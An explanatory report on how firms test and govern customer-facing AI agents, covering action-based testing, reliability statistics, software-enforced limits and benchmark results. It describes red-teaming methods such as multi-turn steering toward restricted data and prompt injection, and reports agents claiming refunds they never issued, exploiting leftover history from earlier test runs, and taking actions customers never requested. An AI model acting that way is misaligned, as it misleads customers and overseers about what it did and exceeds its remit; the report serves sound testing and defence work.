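# Testing and governing AI agents that deal with customers: is industry practice adequate?

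## What is a customer-facing AI agent, and what would count as adequate practice?

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a goal by choosing and taking actions, without needing human approval for every one. A customer-facing agent does this for people outside the firm that runs it. For example, when a bank customer asks for a fee back, the agent looks up the account, applies the bank's policy and issues the refund. When a plumbing firm asks its wholesaler for forty more valves, the agent checks the stock and places the order. Banks, wholesale distributors and consultancies are deploying such agents, and it is an open question whether these firms test and govern them well enough.

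The word "agent" has no agreed definition. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's government-run Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), notes this and lists features that agents commonly share. They plan, make decisions and act with some independence, over several steps, towards a goal that a user has set.

An agent works within an "agentic system", which covers the models, instructions, data, tools, permissions, human approvals and connected systems around one or more agents. Two banks can buy the same model but run agentic systems with very different risks, because one lets the model read balances and the other lets it move money. *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a June 2026 consultation draft from the Financial Stability Board (FSB), has a single glossary entry, "agentic AI", for both the agent and its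 surroundings. The FSB coordinates the work of national financial authorities. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which promotes its own standard for agents, asked for separate definitions in its *Response to Consultation*.

### How an agent handles a request

Suppose a customer writes to her bank that it took a £12 overdraft fee twice in March, and that she would like one of them back. (The case is invented, but the mechanism is the usual one.)

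Software around the model first assembles a text. It starts with the bank's instructions, such as what the refund policy allows and when to hand over to a person, followed by a list of the tools the model may use, with the details each tool needs, and then the customer's message. The model reads all of this and produces the next piece of text, which may be a reply to the customer or a tool call, a request that makes other software do something, such as look up an account or issue a refund.

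Here the model requests the March fees on the account. Ordinary software checks that the agent has permission, runs the query and adds the result to the text the model reads. The result shows two £12 fees on the same day, so the model makes another tool call, for a £12 refund. The payment system issues the refund and returns a confirmation. The model then tells the customer that the money is on its way and makes no further tool call, so the process stops. It would also stop if the software reached a limit on the number of steps, or if a rule passed the case to a member of staff.

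The model acts on the account only by sending requests to other software, which grants or refuses them. The bank can therefore set a limit in the model's instructions or in that software. For example, it can instruct the model to get a person's approval for refunds above £50 and rely on it to comply, or it can program the refund tool to reject anything above £50, whatever the model requests. An agent's operating envelope is the set of approved limits on its tasks, tools, data, customers and amounts of money.

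IMDA distinguishes what an agent can do from how freely it can decide. What it can do depends mainly on its tools and the permissions on them; an agent that can only read a database poses much less risk than one that can write to it. How freely it can decide depends on its instructions and on how closely people are involved. Human involvement ranges from approving every action, to approving only critical steps, such as payments above a set amount, to auditing actions afterwards. According to IMDA, most agents in firms mix fixed rules with some autonomy.

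An agent can fail even when every step it takes works. BCG, a consultancy, and OpenAI, a model developer, describe an example that is more telling because both have an interest in banks buying agents. Their agent helps to assess a credit application. It makes every tool call correctly and verifies the applicant's income, but it assumes that the credit risk is acceptable without checking the credit history. The FSB draft adds that a language model's output is probabilistic, so an agent that relies on one may duplicate tasks, do them in the wrong order or act outside its remit.

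The FSB's June draft suggested adapting personnel controls to treat agents as "synthetic employees", but the FSB dropped the idea from its final guidance in October. According to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026), the final text warns instead that agents "do not reason like humans" and can interpret the goals people set for them in unexpected ways.

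### What firms call an agent

Firms use the word "agent" for at least three things, and a claim about testing means little until it is clear which one they mean.

A chatbot only answers questions. It may look up a document first, but it changes nothing in the firm's records, and any harm it does comes from customers believing its answers and acting on them. Some firms call this an agent too. Stability Solutions, a company that builds blockchain systems for recording data, told IMDA about its "first external-facing agent", named Howard, which answers questions about the company and its products over chat, using selected data. By the definition above, Howard is closer to a chatbot. It is also supervised unusually tightly. Employees vet what outsiders write before it reaches Howard, partly to catch prompt injection, which is text placed in a message, document or web page that leads an agent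 to follow an outsider's instructions.

An agent that acts within the firm's systems can issue a refund, change an address or place an order. The firm runs this agent, as it runs the chatbot, so it can choose the agent's tools, test it and switch it off. Most of what follows concerns agents of this kind.

The customer may also bring an outside agent, such as a personal assistant that logs in to compare savings rates and move money. The bank did not choose the agent's model and cannot read its internal records. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) expects consumers to delegate more of their financial decisions and actions to agents like this, according to *FCA’s Mills Review*, a summary by the law firm Freeths of a review that the FCA's board commissioned. One in five UK consumers say they would use such a system for financial decisions, according to Compare the Cloud's *FCA Mills Review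 signals AI is now part of the financial system*, but saying so in a survey does not mean they would give an agent access to their accounts.

### Who is involved

The deployer is the firm that puts an agent in front of its customers, whether it built or bought the agent. The supplier sells the model, agent or platform that the deployer uses. One agent may have several suppliers, and IMDA distinguishes the model developer, the platform provider, the providers of individual tools and the maker of the finished application. An integrator connects these products to the deployer's accounts, stock records and payment systems. Consultancies often do this work, and one that also uses agents with its own clients is a deployer too.

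In this report, a distributor is a wholesaler that sells goods or technology to other businesses, typically resellers, contractors or manufacturers. A technology distributor can be both a supplier and a deployer of AI agents if it sells them to other firms and uses one to take orders.

With so many firms involved, each can assume that another did the testing. IMDA says deployers remain accountable for what their agents do, and tells them to set out each party's obligations on security, performance and data in contracts. If a supplier's product lacks features such as a log of tool calls, IMDA advises deployers to consider alternatives or a narrower use, such as one without access to sensitive data.

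An assessor examines a system that someone else built. IMDA gives an example from City Developments Limited, a Singapore property company, whose internal agentic system answers staff questions from company data. Knovel Engineering, an AI consultancy, tested whether the system showed users only the data they were entitled to see. Its testers used seven accounts across four areas of the business. Using restricted accounts, they gradually steered the conversation toward forbidden subjects over several turns, for instance by asking about a hotel's quarterly revenue from an account limited to property. They also gave the system partly correct versions of its own instructions to see whether it would fill in the rest. No outside customer was involved, but the same method would work at a bank, where testers would try to get information about another customer's account.

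An assessor reports findings, and the deployer decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A supervisor is a public authority that oversees firms in a sector and can demand changes. Banks have supervisors that examine how they manage risk. A wholesale distributor usually has none, so any pressure to test its agent has to come from customers, insurers, the general law or its own management.

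### The three lines inside a bank

Banks commonly divide responsibility for risk among three groups of staff, which they call lines of defence. The first line is the part of the business that owns the risk. For the refund agent, this might be the department that runs current accounts. That department wants the agent, states what it is for, and assesses the risks and controls. The second line, a separate risk function, challenges that assessment. It might ask why the department rated a wrong refund as minor, or why the tests included no customers with two accounts. The third line, internal audit, checks whether the first two did their jobs and whether the controls work.

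The FSB draft applies this arrangement to AI and calls it essential that audit, evaluation, risk management and testing stay separate from the development team. It also calls for the people who do this work to have the skill and standing to challenge developers effectively, which is a demanding requirement because few risk officers have ever examined in detail how an agent works. All three groups still work for the same bank. AIUC therefore recommends a qualified outside assessor for some systems that a bank rates as material or high-risk, for example where its own staff lack the competence or independence, or where the agent has substantial authority. This advice is sensible, though AIUC has an interest in firms following it.

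### Five criteria of adequacy

The five criteria below define adequate practice in this report. The choice of criteria is a judgement that draws on recommendations from the FSB, IMDA and AIUC, none of which sets out this list. Evidence of what a firm did, such as test records, release decisions, logs and refunds paid, counts towards meeting the criteria, but a press release about responsible AI does not.

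1. Tests examine actions in the configuration released. An accurate, courteous reply can accompany a wrong payment, so testers have to check which tools the agent called, with what permissions and inputs, and in what order. They also need the model version, instructions, tools and permissions that customers will meet, because, as AIUC argues, an assessment of the underlying model alone cannot establish that the configured system is under control.

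2. There are enough tests to support the failure rate claimed. An agent may handle the same request well on Monday and badly on Tuesday, so one success proves little. Even a hundred independent trials without a failure leave room for doubt: an agent that fails 3% of the time would produce such a clean run about once in twenty attempts. On 10,000 refund requests a month, 3% means 300 mistakes.

3. Someone independent of the builder checks them. Builders test the cases they thought of, and they usually have a launch date. Independence comes in degrees, from a risk function in the same bank to an outside assessor with no stake in the sale, and it matters who pays.

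4. Results can stop or restrict release. If no result could have delayed the launch, the tests were paperwork. The FSB draft prefers that firms set their pass marks before they see results, while admitting that this may be harder for agents. It describes a large bank that postponed a machine-learning model for trading after tests showed no consistent gain over the existing model. That model was not an agent, but the bank's decision is the kind of evidence to look for. Restriction can be enough: another example in the draft has a firm bar its new agent from all financial transactions until reviewers have tried to talk it out of its limits.

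5. Monitoring, correction and redress continue afterwards. No set of tests covers everything that customers will ask, and the agent itself may change after release when a supplier updates the model. A material change, meaning a change to the model, instructions, tools, permissions or use that is large enough to require new testing, should send the agent back to the testers. Customers, meanwhile, need a way to reach a person who can reverse a wrong action and make good the loss.

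A reader may reasonably weigh these five differently depending on how easily the firm can undo a mistake. If a distributor's agent can only rebook deliveries, the firm can fix most errors with a phone call the next morning. It might reasonably spend its money on monitoring and correction and little on outside assessors. A bank whose agent sends payments to accounts elsewhere may never get the money back, so the tests before release and the power to refuse release matter more. The FSB draft similarly calls for more robust practices at large, complex and highly connected institutions and where AI serves critical functions, and allows lighter ones elsewhere. Customers might put redress first, since it is the only one of the five they can check for themselves.

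## How does testing an agent's actions differ from testing its answers?

Output testing judges the text a model produces, checking for problems such as inaccuracy, poor tone or harmful content. Action testing judges which tools an agent called, in what order and with what authority, and what changed as a result. A single conversation can pass one test and fail the other, as in the refund agent example.

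Suppose the bank's policy lets the agent refund one fee per customer per year, up to £50, once it has checked the customer's identity. The customer with two £12 overdraft fees from March asks for one back. The agent apologises and says that it has refunded one £12 fee and that the money will reach her account today. A reviewer who reads this reply finds nothing wrong with it, because it is polite, the amount is right and the policy allows the refund.

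The record of tool calls, however, shows that the customer received £24. The payment system paid the £12 refund that the agent requested, but the confirmation got lost, so the agent assumed the request had failed and sent it again. In another run, the agent found two customers with the same name, picked the wrong one and paid £12 to a stranger. The reply could be identical in both runs and in a correct one, so a tester would have to check the payment system to find the error. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from the developer of the Claude models, draws the same distinction for a flight-booking agent. The agent may write that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether the database contains a reservation.

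An agent can also take the right actions but give a wrong answer. Suppose it checks the customer's identity, refunds £12 once to the right account, and then wrongly tells her that she can reclaim a fee every month. The payment records contain no errors. She lets her account go overdrawn in April because she expects the money back, and the bank refuses. Only someone who compares the reply with the policy would catch this mistake, so a bank that starts testing actions still has to test answers.

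In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) separately score whether an agent's actions follow the policy, whether its statements about the policy are true, whether it accurately reports what its tools returned, and whether it did what it claims to have done. The last check catches an agent that promises a refund but never makes the tool call to issue it. They found this pattern repeatedly in OpenAI's GPT-5.

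### How an action test works

A common design comes from *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark by Yao, Shinn and colleagues at Sierra, which sells customer-service agents. The benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks for an invented shop and airline. A bank could test its refund agent in the same way.

The testers first build a copy of the bank's account and payment systems, fill it with invented customers, and connect the agent to it with the instructions, tools and permissions it will have after release. Every run starts from a fresh copy. Otherwise a refund from an earlier run would still be on the account, and the agent would be right to refuse another. Anthropic found that Claude gained an unfair advantage on some internal tests by reading the history left by earlier runs.

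The copy should also fail occasionally, as real systems do. IBM Promontory's *Beyond the Black Box*, a consultancy's paper on how banks should manage the risks of agents, recommends deliberately injecting tool failures and delays. If the test payment system always confirmed promptly, the double refund would never occur in testing.

A second language model plays the customer, following a brief that the agent cannot see. The brief might say that the customer paid two £12 fees, wants one refunded, also has a savings account, and should give their date of birth only if asked. The customer's wording varies between runs, as it would with real customers, but the brief must allow only one correct outcome. If it doesn't specify which account should receive the refund, the agent can make a reasonable choice and still fail the test. Yao and colleagues ran each of their retail tasks more than 40 times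 and checked every task with a low success rate for ambiguity.

The simulated customer can make mistakes too. Cao and colleagues found that it sometimes confirmed an action and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent had no chance to act. Some of these runs counted as successes by accident.

The agent receives the bank's written policy, and the testers use the same policy to work out the right result before the run. Some tasks should end in a refusal, because if every simulated customer deserved a refund, an agent that refunded everybody would get full marks.

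During the run, software records every tool call with its inputs, time and result. IBM Promontory would also keep the original request, the agent's plan and any hand-over from one agent to another. Without the results, a reviewer who finds a payment to the wrong account cannot tell whether the agent misread the customer's record or the bank's system supplied the wrong record.

Once the conversation ends, a program compares the database with its expected state, which here is one £12 refund on the right account and no other change. The comparison is fast and needs no human judgement, and it doesn't depend on how the agent words its replies. τ-bench adds a simple check that the replies contain any facts the customer needed. It scores each check 0 or 1 and multiplies the two, so failing either check fails the task.

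### Why the right result is not enough

Suppose an agent makes a single £12 refund to the right account without checking the customer's identity. The customer is who she says she is, so the final database is correct. But the next person to ask may be a thief, and the agent would pay him too. An agent that looks through another customer's transactions while making a correct refund also leaves the database in the right final state, because reading doesn't change it.

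Yao and colleagues acknowledge this gap, writing that passing their test may be "necessary but not sufficient", since an agent could pass despite processing a return without the customer's explicit confirmation. Cao and colleagues used another model to check the full records of successful τ-bench runs for violations, including false statements as well as forbidden actions. It found at least one in 27% to 78% of these runs, depending on the agent. The figures depend on the grading model's accuracy, though people who checked a random sample of its judgements agreed with 89% of them.

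The final database and the record of steps therefore need separate checks:

| What the agent did | Reply read alone | Final database | Record of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunded £12 twice, reported one refund | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Refunded a stranger's account | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Refunded correctly, misstated the policy | Fail, if the reviewer has the policy | Pass | Pass |
| Refunded correctly, skipped the identity check | Pass | Pass | Fail |

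Testers disagree about how strictly to check an agent's steps. In *T1-Bench* (2026), another benchmark, a conversation passes only if it reproduces all the expected tool calls, with the expected inputs and results. Anthropic considers a fixed sequence of calls too rigid, because agents regularly find valid routes that the test's designers did not think of. Its example is a flight-booking task that its Claude Opus 4.5 model "failed" by finding a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected answer. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* gives advice similar to Anthropic's about agents that write software.

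A bank may not want an agent to find loopholes in its refund policy, even if customers do. But testers don't need to prescribe the order of every step, since an agent can just as well read the fee schedule before the transactions as after them. They can specify only what must happen before a refund and what must never happen. This agent must check the customer's identity before accessing the account, and it must never read another customer's data or refund the same fee twice. Anthropic's sample test for a refund agent is similar. It requires an identity check, a refund of no more than 100 and a confirmation, and it also checks the database and grades the tone.

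### How small error rates add up

A refund may take five or six steps, and a disputed payment many more. If a task needs N steps, and each succeeds with probability p whatever happened before it, the probability that all of them succeed is p^N. For twenty steps at 99% each, this is about 82%, so nearly one task in five contains an error. At 69 steps, the probability falls below one half. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) points out that small improvements in each step are therefore valuable. Raising each step from 99% to 99.9% raises the twenty-step task's chance of success from 82% to 98%.

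Real agents do not follow the formula exactly. An agent may notice that a lookup failed and repeat it, which makes the formula too pessimistic. It may also pick the wrong account at step three and base every later step on that mistake. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) compared the formula with 23,392 runs by ten models and found that success often fell faster than predicted. One model completed 76% of short tasks. For tasks about four times as long, the formula predicted 33%, but the model completed 22%. The paper attributes such gaps to agents persisting in their errors, though long tasks may also contain harder steps.

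*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) warns that when a test mixes easy and hard tasks, the risk of failure can seem to fall as a task goes on, even if it is constant within every task. This happens because the hard tasks fail early and the easy ones remain. To learn how reliably an agent handles a particular request, testers have to run that request many times rather than average over different tasks.

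### Succeeding every time

Yao and colleagues proposed pass^k as a measure for such repeated runs. It is the probability that an agent completes the same task correctly in all of k separate attempts, averaged over tasks. The older measure, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It suits a programmer who can generate eight versions of a program and keep the one that works, but not a bank whose agent issues refunds, because each refund takes effect when it is issued.

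If an agent succeeds on every task 90% of the time, its pass^8 is 0.9^8, or about 43%. Now take an agent that always succeeds on half the tasks and succeeds 80% of the time on the other half. Its average is also 90%, but its pass^8 is about 58%:

½ × 1^8 + ½ × 0.8^8 ≈ 0.50 + 0.08 = 0.58

The difference arises because pass^k raises each task's success rate to the power k before averaging. All of this agent's failures are on half of the tasks, so the other half keep a perfect score however large k is. An agent that always succeeded on nine tasks in ten and always failed on the tenth would have a pass^8 of 90%. An agent with an average success rate of 90% can therefore have a pass^8 anywhere from 43% to 90%.

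All three agents make 100 mistakes in 1,000 requests if customers bring each task equally often. The bank can do much more about the one that always fails on the same tasks. If those tasks are refunds on joint accounts, it can send joint accounts to staff and let the agent handle the rest. It can't do this with an agent that fails one time in ten on every task. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) make a similar case for measuring how an agent fails as well as how often in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*.

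To estimate pass^k, testers run each task n times, with n at least as large as k, and count the successes. Suppose the agent succeeds in nine of ten runs. There are 45 ways to choose eight of those ten runs, and only nine leave out the failure, so the estimate of pass^8 for that task is 9/45, or 20%. The estimate for a single task is very noisy, but averaging over many tasks gives a usable figure.

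Pass^k counts every failure equally, whether it is a £12 overpayment or an emptied savings account. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety violations out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1% would still have a good average.

### What a clean set of tests proves

Suppose the testers draw 5,000 conversations at random from the kind the agent will handle, and find no wrong refunds. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of n clean tests in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

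(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. With 5,000 clean tests, the upper bound on p is 0.0006, or 600 failures per million conversations. A bank with 10,000 refund requests a month could still be making six wrong refunds. The true rate may be much lower, even zero, but the tests have not shown that.

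Doctors have used this "rule of three" for decades. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, an article for surgeons, warns them against assuming that a technique is safe because none of their patients has been harmed. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same reasoning to AI. A system that fails once in 1,000 trials has less than a 1% chance of passing 5,000 tests in a row, while one that fails once in 10,000 has a 61% chance. Testers would need about 300,000 tests without a failure to lower the bound to ten failures per million.

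The bound also assumes that the tests are independent, but testers often produce large numbers of tests by rewording a few cases. Suppose the 5,000 conversations are 200 situations with 25 variations each. If results within a situation have a correlation of only 0.1, a standard correction that Kaur describes reduces the 5,000 tests to the equivalent of about 1,500 independent ones, and the bound rises to roughly 2,000 failures per million.

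Adversarial tests do not by themselves support the bound for ordinary customers. In these tests, people or programs try to make the agent misbehave, for example through prompt injection or by posing as someone else. They choose cases they expect to cause trouble, so the cases are not a random sample of what customers do. If the agent resists 5,000 attacks, 3/n limits its failure rate only on attacks drawn in the same way. Extending the bound to ordinary customers requires some further reason to think that the two failure rates are linked.

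Resisting determined attackers doesn't show that an agent will cope with ordinary customers. The double refund happened without an attacker, because a confirmation was lost. The agent could resist every attack and still pay the wrong account whenever a customer has two. A high failure rate under attack is an equally poor guide to everyday errors. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats the share of attacks that succeed as an estimate that depends on which attacks the testers chose and what they counted as success.

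The number of attempts can also mislead. An expert who runs a campaign of a hundred messages, each adapted to the last reply, has run one trial by Kaur's count. That trial can still be informative if the expert is good at telling weak agents from sound ones. Suppose the expert's campaigns break a weak agent 90% of the time and a sound one 10% of the time. If a campaign fails, the odds that the agent is weak fall by a factor of nine. The bank can estimate the 90% figure by giving the expert a version of the agent with a known weakness, without telling them about it.

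A successful attack is valuable evidence even if nobody can say how often it would happen by chance, because a thief who has a message that produces a refund will send it again. The bank needs random, realistic conversations to estimate its everyday error rate, and adversarial tests to find weaknesses that someone could exploit.

### Limits that do not depend on the model

A £50 refund limit in the model's instructions is weaker than one programmed into the refund tool. The model has to apply the limit correctly every time, and it reads the customer's messages along with the rule. A customer can argue with the model, claim that a manager has already agreed, or hide an instruction in a document. None of this affects a refund tool that compares the amount with £50.

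*AgentPolicyForge* (2026) found that giving Claude Sonnet 5 a written policy cut violations sharply but still left a violation rate of 13% to 15% on the benchmark's tests. When a second model checked each tool call, it also missed some violations. The three checkers tested missed between 10% and 17% of them. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) uses the term "Pretty Please" policies for rules that a firm only asks the model to follow, although software could enforce them. It advises firms to enforce a rule in software wherever they can define it precisely.

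*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) reports tests of agents on the airline tasks of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. Some of the benchmark's tools carry out any well-formed request, including those that the airline's policy forbids. With a cheap model, 78% of the failures left the database wrong without any error message to alert the airline. The researchers then added four "gates", short programs that check each proposed change against the policy and the current database before letting it through. The share of tasks completed correctly rose from 29.6% to 42.0%. The gates also blocked calls in 43 of 250 runs with GPT-5.2, a much stronger model.

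Almost all of the gain came from one gate, which checked whether a booking was eligible for cancellation. Another gate had a precision of 5%, so nearly everything it blocked was a false alarm. Gates added little in the retail tasks, where the tools already enforced their own rules.

Strict enforcement need not make an agent less useful. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) checked every tool call by five small models against a formal version of the policy. The agents carried out at least 33 forbidden calls without the check and none with it. When the software told the agent which rule it had broken, task success did not change significantly. These results show that the check worked as programmed, but they cannot establish whether the programmed policy was the right one.

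In the refund example, a £50 cap could have worked as designed and still not stopped the double refund, because each request was for £12. To prevent that, the payment system has to refuse a second refund of the same fee. To protect strangers' accounts, the refund tool should accept only accounts that belong to the logged-in customer, whatever account number the model supplies. AppSec Labs' *Tool Use, Function Calling and Agency*, a security company's catalogue of tests, includes tests for this kind of missing ownership check and for confirmations that the model can give on the customer's behalf.

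These differences affect how a bank tests the limits it sets on an agent. If the £50 rule is only in the instructions, testers need many conversations in which customers plead, lie, split a large refund into small ones or try prompt injection. This gives a failure rate for those conversations, with the uncertainty described above. If the rule is in the refund tool, testers can leave the model out and send refund requests straight to the tool: for £50, for £50.01, for the same fee twice, for another customer's account and without an identity check. The tool should give the same answer to the same request in the same circumstances, so each case needs only a few tests until someone changes the software.

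Testers at AppSec Labs find out which kind of limit a bank has by logging in as a user with few rights, steering the agent towards a forbidden tool call and seeing what stops it. They don't count a limit as a check if it appears only in the model's instructions. This rule is slightly too strict, since written instructions do reduce violations, but it is a good one for payments.

The software that enforces an agent's rules can contain mistakes too, so testers should check it. *ToolGuardian* (2026) recommends test scenarios written by people who did not write the rules, and mutation tests, in which testers deliberately break a rule to see whether the test suite detects the change. *NOMOS* (2026) describes replaying recorded behaviour through the rules before release. This would also show a bank how many legitimate refunds a new rule would block.

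Someone also has to decide what happens when the check itself crashes. The gates that Reddy and colleagues built let the request through, to avoid blocking legitimate changes. IBM Promontory recommends blocking it. IBM Promontory has the better argument for refunds, because a customer can wait a day for £12, but the bank may never recover a payment to a stranger.

Some rules are too vague for software to enforce. The bank may want its agent to be generous to a customer who has just lost her job, or to notice that someone sounds confused and pass the conversation to a person. The bank can limit the harm from a misjudgement, but it has to leave the judgement to the model or to its staff. To measure how well the model judges, testers have to run many such conversations and have people assess the results.

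## How do agents perform when their actions are tested?

The best current models complete 99% of the tasks in one public test of customer-service agents, but only about half in another. Both tests are derived from τ-bench, which Sierra published in 2024.

The original τ-bench had 115 tasks for an invented shop and 50 for an invented airline. Yao and colleagues found that GPT-4o, one of the strongest models at the time, completed about 61% of the shop tasks and 35% of the airline tasks. The airline's rules were harder to apply because baggage allowances and flight changes depended on the customer's cabin class and membership tier. GPT-4o's chance of completing the same shop task eight times out of eight, a measure called pass^8, was about 25%.

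*τ²-Bench*, published by Barres, Dong and colleagues in June 2025, added tasks set at a telephone company. The agent can't repair the customer's phone directly, so the simulated customer also has tools, and the agent has to talk them through the steps. Agents scored 18 to 25 percentage points lower when they had to guide a customer than when they could do everything themselves, according to *DuplexWorld* (2026), a benchmark for voice agents.

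Models have since nearly solved the telephone tasks. JT-35B-Flash and GLM-5.2 share the top score of 99.1% on the *τ²-Bench Telecom Benchmark* leaderboard, run by the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis. Neither is among the strongest models overall, so the test no longer separates strong models from average ones. The shop and airline tasks are further from solved, but frontier models routinely pass more than 80% of them on the first attempt, according to Sierra's *τ-knowledge*.

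### Banking tasks

Sierra's banking test, released in March 2026, is much harder. For *τ-Knowledge*, Shi, Zytek and colleagues (2026) invented a bank with 698 internal and public documents, on topics ranging from overdraft fees to replacing a stolen card. The agent has to search these documents while the customer waits, whereas in the older tests it receives the whole policy before the conversation starts. It also has to search for some of its tools, because 51 of them appear only in the documents. The average task requires information from about 19 documents and between nine and ten tool calls, and the longest requires 33 calls.

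At launch, the best agent, running on GPT-5.2, completed 25.5% of the 97 tasks in a single attempt. When the researchers gave each agent exactly the documents its task required, so that it did not have to search for them, the best score, from Claude Opus 4.5, was still only 39.7%. Better search would not have fixed most of the failures, since agents also misapplied rules they had been given.

In one task, a customer wants to dispute a transaction and raise her credit limit. The bank automatically refuses a higher limit while a dispute is pending, so the order of the requests matters. Many agents handled them in the order she gave them. In another task, the bank's system shows that a dispute is still under review, but the customer says the bank has approved all his disputes and asks for the money. Many agents believed him and applied the credits.

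Only about 4% of the failures came from trusting a customer in this way, while about 23% came from poor searches and unwarranted assumptions, such as that a question about referral bonuses was about credit cards. These percentages are rough because a language model sorted the failures. A bank should still worry more about misplaced trust, because a customer can exploit it deliberately.

Scores have risen since. Sierra later reported 37.4% for GPT-5.5, and Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* puts Qwen3.8 Max first with 51.3%, followed by Grok 4.6 with 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 with 50.5%. The gap between first and third is less than one task in 97. If the tasks are a sample of the requests a bank might receive, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about ten points in either direction, so the order of the top models is very weak evidence of which is best.

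Scores from different dates are also not strictly comparable, because Sierra's later runs let each model choose among several search methods and the benchmark has numbered versions. *Learning on the Job* (2026), a study of agents that learn from feedback, specifies version 1.0.1, presumably for this reason. The rise from 25% to 51% is probably too large for such changes to explain, but the best agent still fails about half the tasks.

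Sierra also reports that many models carry out the right actions and then add others the customer never asked for, such as filing a fraud dispute along with an order for a replacement card. Someone reading the conversation might mistake this failure for good service.

Voice agents complete fewer tasks than text agents. In *τ-Voice*, Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026) tested voice agents on 278 tasks from the shop, airline and telephone company. A text agent running on GPT-5 completed 85% of the tasks. Voice agents completed 31% to 51% with clean audio, and 26% to 38% with background noise and a range of accents. The gap is closing quickly. Sierra's *τ-voice* reports that the best voice score rose from 30% in August 2025 to 67% in April 2026. Even so, a bank that tests its agent only in text has not tested the voice system its telephone customers will use.

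### Business customers and company rules

Salesforce, which sells software for managing customer records, has published two tests that come closer to a distributor's work. *CRMArena-Pro* (Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2025) contains 4,280 queries about service, sales and price quotations, for firms that sell to consumers and firms that sell to other businesses. In one type of task, the agent must spot a quoted combination of products that the company does not allow. The best agent, which ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed about 58% of tasks when a single message contained everything it needed, and about 35% when it had to ask the customer for details. In nine of the 20 failed conversations that the researchers examined, this agent had not gathered all the necessary information.

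The benchmark tested 2025 models and mostly grades answers, so its success rates are a poor guide to what agents do now. Its confidentiality test is still worth repeating on newer models. Agents almost never refused requests for other customers' personal details, internal sales figures or unpublished company rules. When instructed to decline such requests, Gemini 2.5 Pro declined 24% of those that came in a single message, and its success on ordinary customer questions fell from 39% to 33%. A firm can avoid part of this trade-off by giving the agent no access to other customers' records.

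The newer test, *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026), checks actions thoroughly across 555 tasks in nine areas of business. Each task has its own list of checks, which can cover the agent's tool calls, their inputs and order, the reply, the final records and a set of forbidden actions. An agent must pass every check to complete the task. Sixteen systems completed between 64.3% and 83.6% of the tasks, and Gemini 3.8 Flash completed the most.

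In one run, an agent processed a $15.50 checkout twice. Its reply was acceptable, and it had made the required calls in the required order. The mistake showed only in the customer's loyalty points, which were 310 instead of 155. In 650 runs across the sixteen systems, the agent gave an acceptable reply but failed the task.

Customer support was the hardest of the nine areas. The systems averaged 56% there, and the best scored 68%. That system ran on Muse Glimmer 30B, which ranked only twelfth overall, so a firm that chose its support model by overall ranking would have passed over the most successful one.

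For 165 of the tasks, the list includes things the agent must not do, such as using another customer's identifiers or changing a record unrelated to the request. The agents broke at least one of these prohibitions in 8.8% of the runs on these tasks. That figure includes forbidden calls that a tool rejected, so some of the violations would have done no harm.

But the agents fully completed only 66.8% of the same runs. In about three quarters of the failures, the agent broke no prohibition but didn't do the permitted work correctly. An agent can have a low violation rate because it does very little, so a bank should ask for both the violation and completion rates. Salesforce itself sells customer-service agents. All sixteen systems used its reference set-up, and the same models might score differently in another.

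Rabanser and colleagues checked agents on τ-bench against four rules: make only authorised changes, charge and refund the right amounts, verify identity, and resist attempts to get round the policy. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model. The newest models broke the rules much less often than older ones, and serious violations were rare.

### Has reliability kept up?

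Rabanser and colleagues also tested whether agents have become more reliable as their average success rate has risen. They ran 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on τ-bench and GAIA, a test of general assistants that browse the web and handle files. They ran each task five times, then again with five rewordings of the request, and again with faults injected into the tools.

Their measure of consistency is the average of (2p − 1)² across tasks, where p is the share of runs in which an agent succeeds at a given task. An agent that always succeeds at a task scores 1, and so does one that always fails, because both are perfectly predictable. An agent that succeeds half the time scores 0. One that succeeds nine times in ten scores 0.64, so even occasional failures lower the score substantially.

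Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose substantially, but the overall reliability score, which combines consistency with two other measures, improved only slightly. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, perhaps because τ-bench's customer-service tasks are more structured. Most agents coped well when a tool timed out or returned an error, but many were sensitive to changes of wording that kept the same meaning, such as "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". This is a problem in customer service because a bank cannot standardise the way its customers write.

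Recent models' stated confidence matches their success rate more closely than earlier models' did, and on τ-bench they have generally become better at telling their successes from their failures. A bank could use an agent's stated confidence to pass doubtful cases to staff, provided it first checks that confidence against its own results.

The banking scores allow another comparison, between success in one attempt and success in all of four attempts (pass^4):

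| Agent on Sierra's banking tasks | One attempt | All four attempts | Second figure as a share of the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, searching files with typed commands | 25.5% | 9.3% | 36% |
| GPT-5.2, searching by meaning | 24.7% | 13.4% | 54% |
| GPT-5.5, free to choose a search method | 37.4% | 20.6% | 55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, given the right documents | 39.7% | 26.8% | 68% |

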